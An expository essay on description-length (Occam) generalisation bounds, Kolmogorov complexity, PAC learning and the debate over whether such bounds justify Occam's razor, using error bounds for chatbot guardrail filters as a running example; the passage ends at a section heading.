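# Can description length bound the reliability of AI systems?

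## Description length, error rates and what a bound would have to do

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a predictor chosen on one set of data will do on another. One family of its theorems relates the number of bits needed to write a predictor down to the share of new cases it will get wrong. Roughly, a predictor that fits its data well and has a short description will probably make few errors on further data of the same kind. This idea is related to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. It matters for AI systems because some of these theorems give a numerical upper limit on the error rate, computed from the system and its training data.

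### Errors seen and errors to come

Many companies place filters called guardrail models around their chatbots to label each message safe or unsafe. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) computed bounds on the error rates of five of these models.

A hypothesis is one fully specified filter, with every rule or weight filled in. Its true error is the probability that it mislabels a new message drawn from some stated distribution, say the messages that pass through a particular chatbot. Nobody can observe this number, because nobody has the distribution. What the developers have is a sample: perhaps 10,000 messages that people have labelled by hand. The fraction of those that the filter gets wrong is its training error, provided the developers used the same sample to choose the filter. (Both notions extend from counting mistakes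 to averaging any loss, that is, any score for how bad an answer was. Most of the theorems need the loss to lie between 0 and 1.)

Drawing conclusions about the distribution from a sample requires an assumption about how the sample arose. The usual assumption is i.i.d. sampling, which means that every message, both in the sample and in later use, comes independently from one unchanging distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independent sampling the only unverifiable assumption in his model, and the strength of every result depends on it. This is a substantial assumption for a message filter, because users who discover a phrasing that the filter misses will send more of it, which changes the distribution. Lamb and colleagues state that, in their case, the chatbot's weights, its system prompt, its procedure for producing text and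 the mix of prompts it receives must all stay the same. Adversarial prompts are allowed, as long as they make up the same proportion of the sample as of later use.

Even under i.i.d. sampling, a guarantee can only be probabilistic, because an unlucky sample may look nothing like the distribution. Langford's example is a weather forecaster who always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. The exact calculation puts the true error between 0.30 and 0.47 with 90% confidence, and the same figures would hold for a message filter that got 38 of 100 fresh messages wrong. The 90% means that if the procedure were repeated many times with new samples, at least nine in ten of the resulting intervals would contain the true error. It does not follow that this particular interval has a 90% chance of containing it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: Regularization*,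 warns against this inference, because a guarantee that holds before the sample arrives needs further argument to support a conclusion about the hypothesis selected afterwards. He still accepts such guarantees as a justification, as does most of the field.

Langford's interval is valid only if the forecaster made up his mind before the 100 days began. Training breaks this condition. Suppose that 1,000 candidate filters each label messages by tossing a coin, and the developers keep whichever does best on ten labelled messages. Each candidate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so the chance that at least one does is about 62%. That filter would have a training error of zero and a true error of one half. A valid bound on the true error has to account for the number of candidates, and description length is a way to do this when that number is very large or even infinite.

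### Codes that add up

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to write it down in a code fixed in advance. Fixing the code in advance matters because the developers could otherwise wait to see which filter won, give it the one-bit name "0" and call it simple.

The codes in question are prefix codes, in which no codeword begins another. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives a small one for four symbols:

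| Symbol | Codeword | Length | Weight 2^(−length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 1/4 |
| C | 110 | 3 | 1/8 |
| D | 111 | 3 | 1/8 |

If A, B, C and D are coded as 0, 10, 110 and 111, a reader can split the stream 0111010110 from left to right into A, D, A, B, C without looking ahead. If they are coded as 10, 110, 1 and 0 instead, the stream 110 could mean B, CA or CCD.

The weights in the last column sum to exactly 1. Kraft's inequality generalises this. For any binary prefix code with codeword lengths l₁, l₂, and so on,

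Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1,

and conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality there is a prefix code with those lengths. The proof is a picture. Read each codeword as the opening digits of a binary fraction, so that 0 owns the stretch of the number line from 0 to 1/2, 10 owns the stretch from 1/2 to 3/4, and so on. A codeword of length l owns a stretch of length 2^(−l). Two stretches can overlap only if one codeword begins the other, which a prefix code rules out, and so they all fit side by side between 0 and 1.

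Short codewords are therefore scarce. At most 1,024 filters can have ten-bit codewords, and a designer who shortens one filter's codeword must eventually lengthen others. The weights therefore also behave like probabilities, with more weight on shorter descriptions, whether or not anyone believes that shorter hypotheses are more probable.

A code can be short because it leaves out most of the system it describes. Lamb and colleagues start from a guardrail model with eight billion weights and leave it frozen. In one very small configuration they learn only 32 adjustments, one for each layer, and store each in two bits. With a 16-bit scale factor, the total is 80 bits. Making the string self-delimiting, so that a reader can tell where it ends, brings it to 91 bits by their formula. This count excludes the frozen model because it is part of the decoder, the fixed machinery that turns a code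 into a hypothesis. Excluding it is legitimate as long as the decoder does not depend on the sample.

### The shortest program

An engineer's choice of prefix code is somewhat arbitrary. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently worked out how to define the shortest description of a string in any code. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer, meaning a machine that can run any program. In the version used here, the programs form a prefix code, so Kraft's inequality applies to them.

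A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly do not, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of tosses. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that at least a fraction 1 − 2^(−c) of all strings of length n have K(x) ≥ n − c, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

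The definition mentions a fixed computer, and one might worry that everything depends on which. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For two suitable universal machines U and V there is a constant b, which depends on the machines and not on x, such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ b for every string x.

The reason is that a program for V will run on U when preceded by a program that makes U imitate V, and the length of that added program is the same for every x. In Bédard's example, the shortest LISP and Python programs for a string differ in length by at most the size of an interpreter. The machines do need to be "suitable", however. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a universal machine that accepts a program only if it is written twice in a row. Every complexity doubles on that machine, so no constant bounds the difference.

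Textbooks usually treat b as negligible, which is reasonable for long strings but not for short ones. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* uses a language designed to be tiny, yet the upper limit it proves on the complexity of a number x is still the length of a standard codeword for x plus 338 bits. Those 338 bits are negligible compared with a string of a billion bits, but they are about four times the length of the 80-bit filter adjustment above. For small objects, the choice of language can therefore decide which of two hypotheses is simpler.

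A worse defect is that no program can compute K. Bédard proves this by contradiction. If some program M could compute K(x) for any string x, a second program could use M to go through the strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds B bits. The second program consists of M, a few instructions and the number B, which takes only about 2 log₂ B bits to write. If M and the instructions come to 10,000 bits and B is 20,000, the whole program is about 10,030 bits long. But the string it prints has a complexity above 20,000 bits, which means that no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can print it, so M cannot exist.

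K(x) can still be bounded from above, because it is at most the length of any program that prints x. A file compressor provides such a bound, since the compressed file and the decompressor together form a program that prints the original. One can even approach K from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the shortest one so far that has printed x. The recorded length eventually reaches the true value, but there is no general way to tell when it has. As Vitányi remarks, someone who estimates K with a real compressor never knows how close the estimate is. Ordinary compressors detect no pattern in the binary digits of π, for example, though a short program can print as many of them as one likes. No computable function can approach K from below, and by a theorem of Chaitin's, a given formal system cannot prove any lower limit on K above a certain size.

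This asymmetry is useful for error bounds. The upper limit on true error rises with description length, so overestimating the length gives a looser but still valid limit. Lamb and colleagues rely on this when they replace the K in their theorem with the length of an actual prefix code to get a computable limit.

### Three claims about simplicity

People who appeal to simplicity may mean any of three claims, and support for one is not necessarily support for another.

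One claim is that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. The philosopher Richard Swinburne, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* entry, holds it to be an ultimate a priori principle that "simplicity is evidence for truth". In 1921, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed a similar postulate, which gives simpler equations a higher prior probability. Karl Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts. For example, every circle is an ellipse, so "the orbit is a circle" cannot be more probable than "the orbit is an ellipse". There are also different kinds of simplicity. Astronomers who postulated Neptune kept their laws short by adding an object to the world. Description length measures only how short a statement is, regardless of how many things the statement is about.

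A different claim is that a simple hypothesis which fits the data has a low error rate. Several theorems establish versions of this claim. *Bridging Predictive Coding and MDL* (2025) assumes a prefix code over the hypotheses, a loss between 0 and 1 and i.i.d. data, and derives an upper limit on true error in terms of training error, code length and confidence. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) uses a related result, in which description length controls how far the error on a test set can exceed the error on the training set. Neither result assumes that the world is simple. If unsafe messages follow no short rule, no short filter will fit the sample, so the training error will be high and the limit on true error will be high too. The theorem will still hold, but it will give no assurance that the filter is reliable. A filter that flags a dozen words might also have a low error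 rate on today's messages without coming close to capturing what makes a message dangerous.

Scholars have disputed for decades whether such theorems justify Occam's razor. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: The Core Argument*, lists computer scientists and philosophers on both sides and argues for a qualified version that concerns classes of hypotheses, not individual ones. His later paper presents the preference for simplicity as a way to get such guarantees, and explicitly not as an assumption that the truth is simple. That seems the right way to read the theorems, whether or not they justify Occam's razor.

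The error theorems do not support the remaining claim, that a short program is easy to check, because they do not cover the work of establishing what a program will do. Security engineers have long advised keeping critical mechanisms small, but their reason is that people have to inspect them line by line. The 80-bit adjustment is extremely simple for the purposes of an error bound, yet an auditor who wanted to know why the filter let a given message through would also have to deal with the eight billion frozen weights. A short program's behaviour can also be hard to predict. Vitányi notes that the longest running time among halting machines with n states grows faster than any computable function of n. Conversely, a long lookup table of approved messages may be tedious to audit but is not very difficult.

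### What makes a bound checkable

Many true theorems about error rates don't help someone decide whether to deploy a filter. To help with that decision, a bound has to meet three conditions.

Every term in the bound must be computable, so that a second party can count the bits and repeat the arithmetic. This rules out formulas that contain the Kolmogorov complexity K(h) or that hold only up to a constant nobody has worked out. A formula can use the training error, the sample size, the length of an actual code and a chosen probability of failure.

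A bound must state every assumption so that people can ask whether it holds in the case at hand. Lamb and colleagues assume an i.i.d. sample, a loss between 0 and 1, and a decoder and a weighting of hypotheses that do not depend on the sample. They assume nothing about how the training algorithm works. Some of these assumptions are easier to confirm than others. The range of the loss follows from its definition. Records, if somebody kept them, can show whether the decoder and weighting came before the sample, but with a pretrained model one also has to ask whether the sample was already in its training data. Independence cannot be confirmed from the sample. The best support for it is control over the sampling, for instance drawing messages at random from the chatbot's logs, but even that provides no evidence about next year's messages.

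Finally, the bound must be low enough to be informative. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 1.3 is correct but adds no information, and is called vacuous. Even a bound below 1 is often too high to be useful. If half of the messages are unsafe, guessing gives an error rate of 0.5. If only one message in ten is unsafe, a filter that always answers "safe" has an error rate of 0.1 but catches no unsafe messages, and a bound of 0.15 does not rule out that filter.

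## How code length yields a bound on the error rate

The Occam bound is the simplest bound that can meet these conditions. Its proof starts with one filter that the developers fixed before they saw any labelled messages, and then accounts for how much looser the bound must be when they choose among many filters.

### One filter, fixed in advance

Suppose the developers write a filter and only then draw n labelled messages at random. Each message produces a loss between 0 and 1. The average of these losses will usually be close to the true error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often it will be much too low. For any gap g,

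Pr(true error ≥ average loss + g) ≤ e^(−2ng²).

Seldin (2025) gives a full proof in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, roughly as follows. Let D be n times the true error minus the sum of the observed losses, so that the bad event is D ≥ ng. For any positive λ, this is the same event as e^(λD) ≥ e^(λng). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity reaches a level t with probability at most its mean divided by t, so the probability of the bad event is at most the mean of e^(λD) divided by e^(λng). Because the messages are independent, the mean of e^(λD) is a product of n means, one for each message, and each is at most e^(λ²/8) by Hoeffding's lemma. The probability of the bad event is therefore at most e^(nλ²/8 − λng), which is smallest at λ = 4g, where it equals e^(−2ng²).

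The proof uses independence to turn the mean of a product into a product of means, and the result fails without it. If the sample is one message copied n times, the average loss will be 0 or 1 however large n is.

Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen failure probability d and solving for g gives a more useful form. With probability at least 1 − d,

true error ≤ average loss + √( ln(1/d) / (2n) ).

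The second term is the penalty. It is 0.043 for d = 0.05 and n = 792, the number of labelled examples in the smallest benchmark that Lamb and colleagues used. A filter that got 5% of those examples wrong would have a true error of at most about 9.3%, provided nobody had used the examples to choose the filter.

### Sharing out the failure probability

Training violates that condition, as the example of the 1,000 coin-tossing filters showed. When one of them labels all ten messages correctly, the inequality for a single filter would put its true error at no more than 0.39, but the true error is 0.5.

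The repair is the union bound, which is the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. If there are M candidate filters, each can have a failure probability of d/M, and then the probability that any of them fails is at most d. So with probability at least 1 − d, all M filters satisfy

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln M + ln(1/d)) / (2n) ).

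This bound holds for every candidate at once, so it holds for the winner, however it was chosen. For the coin-tossing filters the penalty is 0.70, which is too large to be useful but consistent with their true error rate. The penalty grows slowly with M. Going from a thousand candidates to a million only doubles ln M, from 6.9 to 13.8.

Equal shares don't work if there are infinitely many candidates, because each share would be zero. But nothing in the argument requires the shares to be equal. Seldin describes d as a "confidence budget" that one can divide unevenly, and a prefix code is a way of dividing it. Give a filter whose codeword has L bits the share d × 2^(−L). By Kraft's inequality the shares add up to at most d. Putting d × 2^(−L) in place of d in the inequality for a single filter, and noting that ln(1/(d × 2^(−L))) = L ln 2 + ln(1/d), gives the Occam bound. With probability at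 least 1 − d, every filter that has a codeword satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2n) ).

The only thing the proof uses about short codewords is that there cannot be many of them.

Langford applies this to a weather forecaster that was wrong on 38 of 100 days. Suppose those days were also used to choose the forecaster, and the rule "always predict no rain" was assigned a tenth of the failure probability beforehand. The interval for the true error rate then widens from 0.30–0.47 to 0.26–0.51. A tenth corresponds to a codeword of only about 3.3 bits, and a longer codeword would widen the interval further.

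Decision trees, which classify an input by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, show how the penalty differs between simple and complicated candidates. Seldin counts 2^(2^k) trees of depth k, one for each way of labelling the 2^k endpoints, and gives each tree a share that corresponds to 2^k + k + 1 bits. On 792 examples with d = 0.05, a tree of depth 3 takes 12 bits and has a penalty of 0.08, while a tree of depth 10 takes 1,035 bits and has a penalty of 0.67. The deeper tree's training error rate would have to be 59 percentage points lower for it to get the better limit.

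This reasoning also applies to neural networks, because a computer stores each weight to finite precision rather than as an arbitrary real number. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* that, once the architecture is fixed, every network people train and deploy therefore belongs to a finite set and has a finite code.

### Filters that make no training errors

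When the training error is zero, a more direct argument gives a better result. A filter whose true error is at least ε labels one random message correctly with probability at most 1 − ε, and n independent messages with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is no more than e^(−εn). Setting this equal to the filter's share, d × 2^(−L), and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − d, every filter without training errors satisfies

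true error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / n.

The square root has gone. Four times as much data now cuts the limit to a quarter, where before it only halved the penalty.

Most real filters make a few training errors, and for them the square-root formula is wasteful. Langford gives a version based on the exact binomial distribution, along with an approximation that is easier to write down. If q is the training error, the true error is at most the largest p between q and 1 for which

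q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / n.

With an 80-bit code, 792 examples, d = 0.05 and a training error of 5%, this gives an upper limit of about 18% on the error rate. The square-root formula gives 24%.

A cleverer proof could not do much better than the exact version from the same information. Langford constructs a learning problem in which the exact version fails with probability at least d − d², which is 4.75% when d is 5%. In his construction, each classifier reads a different feature of the input, the features err independently, and every true error is exactly at the limit. The failures hardly overlap, so adding up their probabilities only slightly overstates the chance that at least one occurs. In practice, many classifiers behave alike and fail on the same samples. A bound that accounts for this can be lower, which is one attraction of the PAC-Bayes bounds.

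### The size of the penalty

For the 80-bit adjustment to a guardrail model, with L = 80, n = 792 and d = 0.05, the sum L ln 2 + ln(1/d) is 55.45 + 3.00 = 58.45. Dividing by 2 × 792 and taking the square root gives a penalty of 0.19. With no training errors, the limit on the error rate would be 58.45/792, or 0.074.

Choosing among 2^80 adjustments, more than a septillion, therefore raises the penalty from 0.043 to 0.19. That seems a remarkably small increase for so many options, although 0.19 is still large for a safety filter. With more data the penalty shrinks, and at 300,000 examples it is only 0.01 for the same 80 bits.

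(Using L = 80 is legitimate if the developers commit to this one format beforehand, because no 80-bit string is the beginning of another. If they want a code that also covers adjustments of other lengths, they need the self-delimiting string of 91 bits, and the penalty becomes 0.20.)

With a code of a million bits and 300,000 examples, the penalty is 1.07, so the bound is vacuous even if the training error is zero. The formula for zero training error gives 2.3, which is also vacuous. Codes of this size are common. Lamb and colleagues adapted their guardrail models on a dataset of 300,567 examples using standard LoRA, a popular method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. The codes were between 0.8 million and 28 million bits long, and all the resulting bounds were vacuous.

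If L is large, ln(1/d) hardly matters, so the penalty depends almost entirely on the ratio L/n. The penalty reaches 1 when L ln 2 = 2n, which is 2/ln 2 ≈ 2.9 bits per example. The table gives the ratio at which the penalty reaches various levels, again ignoring ln(1/d).

| Penalty | Bits per example, any training error | Bits per example, zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
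| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.00029 | 0.014 |

A developer who wants a penalty of 0.1 therefore needs about 35 examples for every bit of code, or about 7 if the filter makes no training errors. For a penalty of 0.01, the 35 rises to almost 3,500. An uncompressed model with eight billion 16-bit weights takes 128 billion bits, so bringing its penalty below 1 would take about 44 billion labelled examples. People who compute such bounds put so much effort into compression because a shorter code reduces the number of examples needed.

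The threshold makes sense because a filter can memorise the labels of n messages in n bits, one for each label, if the code may refer to the messages by their position in the sample. Memorising those labels does not help it classify new messages. At one bit per example with no training errors, the exact calculation (solving (1 − ε)^n = 2^(−n), with d left out) gives a limit of one half, which is the error rate of guessing.

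### Occam algorithms

In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of efficient learning, now called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". A PAC learner must output, with probability at least 1 − d, a hypothesis whose true error is at most ε, and the examples and computing time it needs may grow only polynomially as the problem gets larger or as ε and d get smaller. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, brought the connection between short descriptions and low error into learning theory. They proved that a PAC learner exists whenever a polynomial-time method can find, for any sequence of observations, a nearly minimal hypothesis consistent with all of them.

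Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in *An Introduction to Computational Learning Theory*, give the definition in a convenient form. Some unknown target rule labels n examples without error. An Occam algorithm is one that always outputs a hypothesis which agrees with all n labels and whose length is at most

(w × s)^α × n^β bits,

where w is the number of bits in one input, s is the length of the shortest description of the target rule, and α and β are constants with α ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ β < 1.

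The most important condition is β < 1, which requires the hypothesis's length to grow more slowly than the number of examples. A table that lists every example with its label fails this condition because it takes w + 1 bits per example, so its length grows in proportion to n. A hypothesis that meets the condition may still be much longer than the target rule. The definition allows this because finding the shortest consistent hypothesis is often computationally hard.

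The theorem states that the output of an efficient Occam algorithm has a true error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − d, once n exceeds a constant times

(1/ε) ln(1/d) + ((w × s)^α / ε)^(1/(1−β)).

This follows from the formula for zero training error. If L is at most A × n^β, where A = (w × s)^α, the bound on the true error is at most A ln 2 / n^(1−β) + ln(1/d)/n. Both terms shrink to zero as n grows.

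However, they may shrink very slowly. If A = 100, ε = 0.05 and we ignore the term with d, about 1,400 examples are enough when β = 0. The number rises to 1.9 million when β = 1/2 and to about 10^31 when β = 0.9. All three cases count as polynomial. The theorem was meant to separate learning problems that an efficient algorithm can solve from those for which nobody has shown this, not to certify a particular filter.

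An example from Kearns and Vazirani, adapted here to messages, shows what an Occam algorithm can gain. A rule flags a message if it contains every required word and no forbidden word. Each word in a vocabulary of 10,000 may be required, forbidden or ignored, so there are 3^10,000 such rules. A simple algorithm starts with the rule that both requires and forbids every word, then deletes every condition that an unsafe message in the sample violates. The remaining rule fits the whole sample. By the formula for zero training error, this algorithm needs about 220,000 examples for ε = d = 0.05.

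Suppose, though, that the true rule mentions only five words. A second algorithm takes the conditions that survived and looks for a small set of them that still excludes all the safe messages. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. But a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly picks the condition that excludes the most remaining messages, needs at most 5 ln n conditions. Each is one of 20,000 possible conditions, so it takes about 14.3 bits to write down. With the same data and the same true rule, the second algorithm outputs a shorter hypothesis, which reduces the number of examples required to about 9,200.

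Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990. For many kinds of target rule, if a PAC learner exists, then an Occam algorithm exists too (recounted in Keinath-Esmail, 2023, *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*).

The main drawback of the 1987 setting for a filter in use is that it assumes error-free labels and a hypothesis that fits them perfectly. People who label messages disagree with one another, and no short rule will reproduce all their decisions. The Occam bound with a training error term avoids both assumptions.

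### Conditions of validity

The bound does need three other conditions, each of which corresponds to a step in the proof.

Hoeffding's inequality applies only when the loss is bounded. If the loss ranges over an interval of width Δ instead of 1, the penalty in the square-root formula is Δ times as large, as Lotfi and colleagues show. If the loss has no upper limit, there is no such bound, because a very rare case with an enormous loss could dominate the true average yet be missing from almost every sample. This is a practical problem for language models because their usual score, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next, can be arbitrarily large.

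The examples must also be drawn independently from the same distribution as the messages the filter will classify. It is easy to overstate n when examples depend on one another. If 792 labelled messages are 99 messages copied eight times each, the correct n is 99, and the penalty for an 80-bit code rises from 0.19 to 0.54. The words in a document depend on one another, so Lotfi and colleagues count each document as one example, although this makes n far smaller.

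Finally, the developers must fix the code before they see the sample. Seldin gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise. A university has 200 students, and a classifier has to predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day of the month. ID numbers carry no information about birthdays. A sample of 100 random draws covers at most half of the students. A lookup table can get all the sampled students right, but it can only guess about the others, so its true error will on average be at least 1/4.

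There are 2^200 possible tables, so a code that treats them equally gives each one 200 bits. The penalty is then 0.84, which makes the bound correct but too loose to be useful. Suppose the developers instead look at the sample, find a table that fits it, and design a new prefix code that gives this table the one-bit codeword "0". The formula for zero training error then limits the error rate to (0.69 + 3.0)/100, or 3.7%. The arithmetic is right and the code satisfies Kraft's inequality, but this limit is false for practically every sample, when it should be false for at most one in twenty. The proof fails because the table's share of the failure probability now depends on the data, while Hoeffding's inequality and the argument for zero training error apply only to a share chosen without the data.

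Few developers would make this mistake so blatantly, but it is harder to spot in the decoder, for example if the decoder contains the lookup table and the code contains only the instruction to use it. A milder form is to try several compression schemes and report whichever gives the shortest code. This is allowed if the developers count the bits needed to specify which scheme they chose. Lamb and colleagues add ⌈log₂ K⌉ bits to the description when they select among K configurations. Choosing among five levels of numerical precision adds three bits, which would raise the penalty in the 80-bit example from 0.192 to 0.195. Counting a choice among a few alternatives adds so little to the penalty that there is little excuse for leaving it out.

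### What the probability refers to

Only the training error varies from sample to sample, so Seldin recommends reading such bounds as statements about the training error rather than the true error. On this reading, with probability at least 1 − d over the draw of the sample, no filter's training error is below its true error by more than that filter's penalty.

As with the forecaster's interval, the theorem does not imply that this particular filter is good with probability 1 − d. Suppose that all 1,000 candidates classify messages by tossing coins, so that each has a true error of 0.5, and that the developers test them on 100 messages. With equal shares and d = 0.05, the penalty is 0.22, so the limit falls below 0.5 only if some candidate gets at most 27 messages wrong. This happens in far fewer than one sample in twenty, which is consistent with the theorem, but every certificate with a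 limit below 0.5 is false because the true error is 0.5.

Calculating the probability that this particular filter is good requires knowing how common good filters were among the candidates. The Occam bound does not require this information, because the weights 2^(−L) only divide up the failure probability. Langford puts "prior" in quotation marks for this reason.

The distinction matters most when there are many certificates and people notice only the impressive ones. If twenty companies each certify a filter on their own independent sample with d = 0.05, the probability that at least one certificate is false can be as high as 64%. A smaller d reduces this probability and loosens the bound only slightly. Lowering d from 0.05 to one in a million has the same effect on the bound as adding 15.6 bits to the code, and it raises the penalty in the 80-bit example from 0.19 to 0.21. A smaller d reduces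 the risk of an unlucky sample, but not the risk that the i.i.d. assumption is false.

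## Whether simplicity is what makes the bound work

People often present the Occam bound as a justification of Occam's razor. Blumer and colleagues wrote in 1987 that the razor "produces hypotheses that with high probability will be predictive of future observations". Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A short rule that fits a large sample probably has a low true error.
2. A long rule that fits the same sample comes with a much weaker assurance, or none.
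3. Short rules are simple and long rules are complicated.
4. So simplicity makes a rule that fits more trustworthy, and of two rules that fit equally well one should prefer the simpler.

The statement about short rules is the theorem from the previous section, and nobody in this debate disputes it. The statement about long rules is also true, but a long codeword raises the limit on a rule's error without raising the error itself, so the long rule may well be the more accurate of the two. The weak point is the inference to the conclusion, which assumes that short rules get lower limits because they are simple, when the reason might be some other property that short rules have.

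Even if the argument succeeded, it would concern a model's accuracy, not its truth. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) points out in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* that a model known to be wrong can still predict better than its rivals. This can happen when the correct model has too many unknown quantities to estimate accurately from the sample.

### A short list of very long rules

Shalizi's main objection is a counterexample. It starts with a list of all possible rules, numbered from shortest to longest, and keeps only those whose number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the sample size n. For n = 792 there are 138 such primes, so 138 rules remain. Most are extremely long. The rule for m = 5 takes about 7,300 bits to write out, the rule for m = 7 about 2.3 million, and the rule for m = 11 about a trillion. The 133 rules for larger primes are longer still.

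Suppose one of these rules labels all 792 examples correctly. If a 5% failure probability is split into 138 equal shares, the formula for zero training error limits the rule's true error to 1%. The limit is 7.4% for an 80-bit guardrail adjustment that also makes no errors on 792 examples.

Shalizi concludes that the proof works because there are few short strings, and so few short rules. Anyone who finds a good short rule has searched only a small set, and the proof would work equally well with any other small set.

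His rules are arguably simple, because a short program can compute 11^(11^11) and print the rule with that number, so the rule's Kolmogorov complexity is low. But the argument also works without such a formula. Suppose the list instead contained 138 neural networks, each with a million one-bit weights set by coin tosses. Almost certainly, none of them would have a description much shorter than a million bits, except for its place on the list. If one of them labelled all 792 examples correctly, the limit would again be 1%. A defender of the razor can still call that network simple because "number 57 on the list" is a short description, but then "simple" only means "on a short list that somebody fixed in advance".

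The guardrail adjustments are a real example of such a list. The bound is low because there are only 2^80 candidates, even though each one is a network with eight billion weights.

Not every preference produces a short list. Shalizi asks why choosing the simplest theory should lead to the truth any better than choosing the one whose statement contains the fewest letters "e". The two preferences differ for the purposes of the bound because infinitely many statements contain no "e", so preferring fewer "e"s doesn't narrow the search enough. Preferring short statements does, and so does preferring Shalizi's 138 rules.

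The computer scientist Judea Pearl made the same point in 1978, nine years before Blumer and colleagues published their theorem. He analysed learners that consider only hypotheses below some level of complexity. As Sterkenburg recounts, Pearl found that this restriction improves the guarantee, but added that the role of simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis". An arbitrary set with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results.

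In 1999 Pedro Domingos, another computer scientist, distinguished two versions of Occam's razor. He accepted that simpler hypotheses are preferable because simplicity is desirable in itself, but rejected the claim that the simpler of two hypotheses with the same training error is likely to have the lower true error. On his reading, the theorems apply when someone picks a small set of hypotheses before seeing the data and finds "by good fortune" that one of them fits, but they don't show which set to pick.

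### Whether the list contains a good rule

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann makes this objection in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020) by constructing an algorithm that prefers complex rules. An Occam algorithm limits the length of its output, so it in effect searches only the C shortest rules, for some number C. The proof that it learns depends only on how many rules there are, so Herrmann's "Anti-Occam" algorithm can search the C most complex rules for inputs of a given size and learn from the same number of examples. If the theorem about Occam algorithms justified a preference for simple rules, Herrmann's theorem would justify a preference for complex ones.

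Either search can succeed only if one of the C rules fits the sample, and nobody knows the target rule in advance. Herrmann concludes that the space of hypotheses must have a similarity property, meaning roughly that the C rules always include one close enough to the target to agree with the sample. He regards this unstated assumption as "doing most of the work". The assumption is strong, since the 138 random networks, for example, would almost certainly all fail to fit the sample.

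The Oxford physicists Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025) that the Anti-Occam algorithm is not well-posed. In many languages a rule has infinitely many descriptions, because one can pad a program with instructions that do nothing, so there is no longest description and no most complex rule. Counting only the shortest description of each rule would restore a maximum, but finding that description is NP-hard for some kinds of rule.

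They also consider a version that searches every rule above some minimum length, to be sure of including a long target. For inputs with k yes-or-no features there are 2^(2^k) possible rules, and almost all of them are long, so this list is far too big. With k = 20 and ε = d = 0.05, the formula for zero training error requires about 14.5 million examples, although only about a million different inputs exist.

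In a remark added to his note, Shalizi sympathises with much of the reply but doubts that it is fair to call Herrmann's algorithms ill-defined. They seem to him well-defined but dependent on the representation, as the original Occam algorithms are. He seems to be right, since Keinath-Esmail and Louis themselves allow that the algorithm exists in languages with finitely many descriptions, and any format with a maximum file size is such a language.

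Their better argument is that searching by code length eventually includes any target with a finite description, even if the learner knows nothing else about it. Code lengths start at zero, so a learner can search all rules of up to 10 bits, then all rules of up to 20 bits, and so on. In the 1987 definition, the permitted length is never below the target's length, so an Occam algorithm needs no similarity assumption. Other small sets of rules are not guaranteed to include the target. A learner that knew the target's number came from a particular sequence of primes could do very well by searching only those numbers, but without that knowledge it would have no reason to look there.

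The number of examples needed may be very large, however. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidates and, at ε = 0.05, requires about 14 more examples. A 200-bit target therefore needs about 2,800 examples, and a million-bit target about 14 million.

The guarantee also doesn't require simple rules to come first. Someone could put the 138 random networks at the top of the list and all other rules after them in order of length, and the list would still reach every target. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept this, writing that any discrete parameter with a lower limit could play the same role in principle and that description length is "just a convenient one". They also agree with Herrmann that Occam algorithms give no epistemic justification for Occam's razor, that is, no reason to think simpler hypotheses are more credible. They think the algorithms are useful when a learner has little information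 about the target. They call the 1987 paper's remarks about the razor "decorative prose" that readers should not hold to the standards of the mathematics.

Herrmann also complained that the theorem shows only that Occam algorithms are PAC learners, and said the converse would be more interesting. Board and Pitt's partial converse covers classes in which any rule can be changed to give the opposite answer on a finite list of inputs and still belong to the class. Roughly, the method is to run the PAC learner and then add the sample points it got wrong as exceptions.

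Keinath-Esmail and Louis don't think this supports Occam's razor, because it shows that an Occam algorithm exists for such a class but not that it beats other learners. The construction supports their view. The amended rule is short relative to the sample because the learner was already accurate enough to leave few exceptions.

### One rule, two lengths

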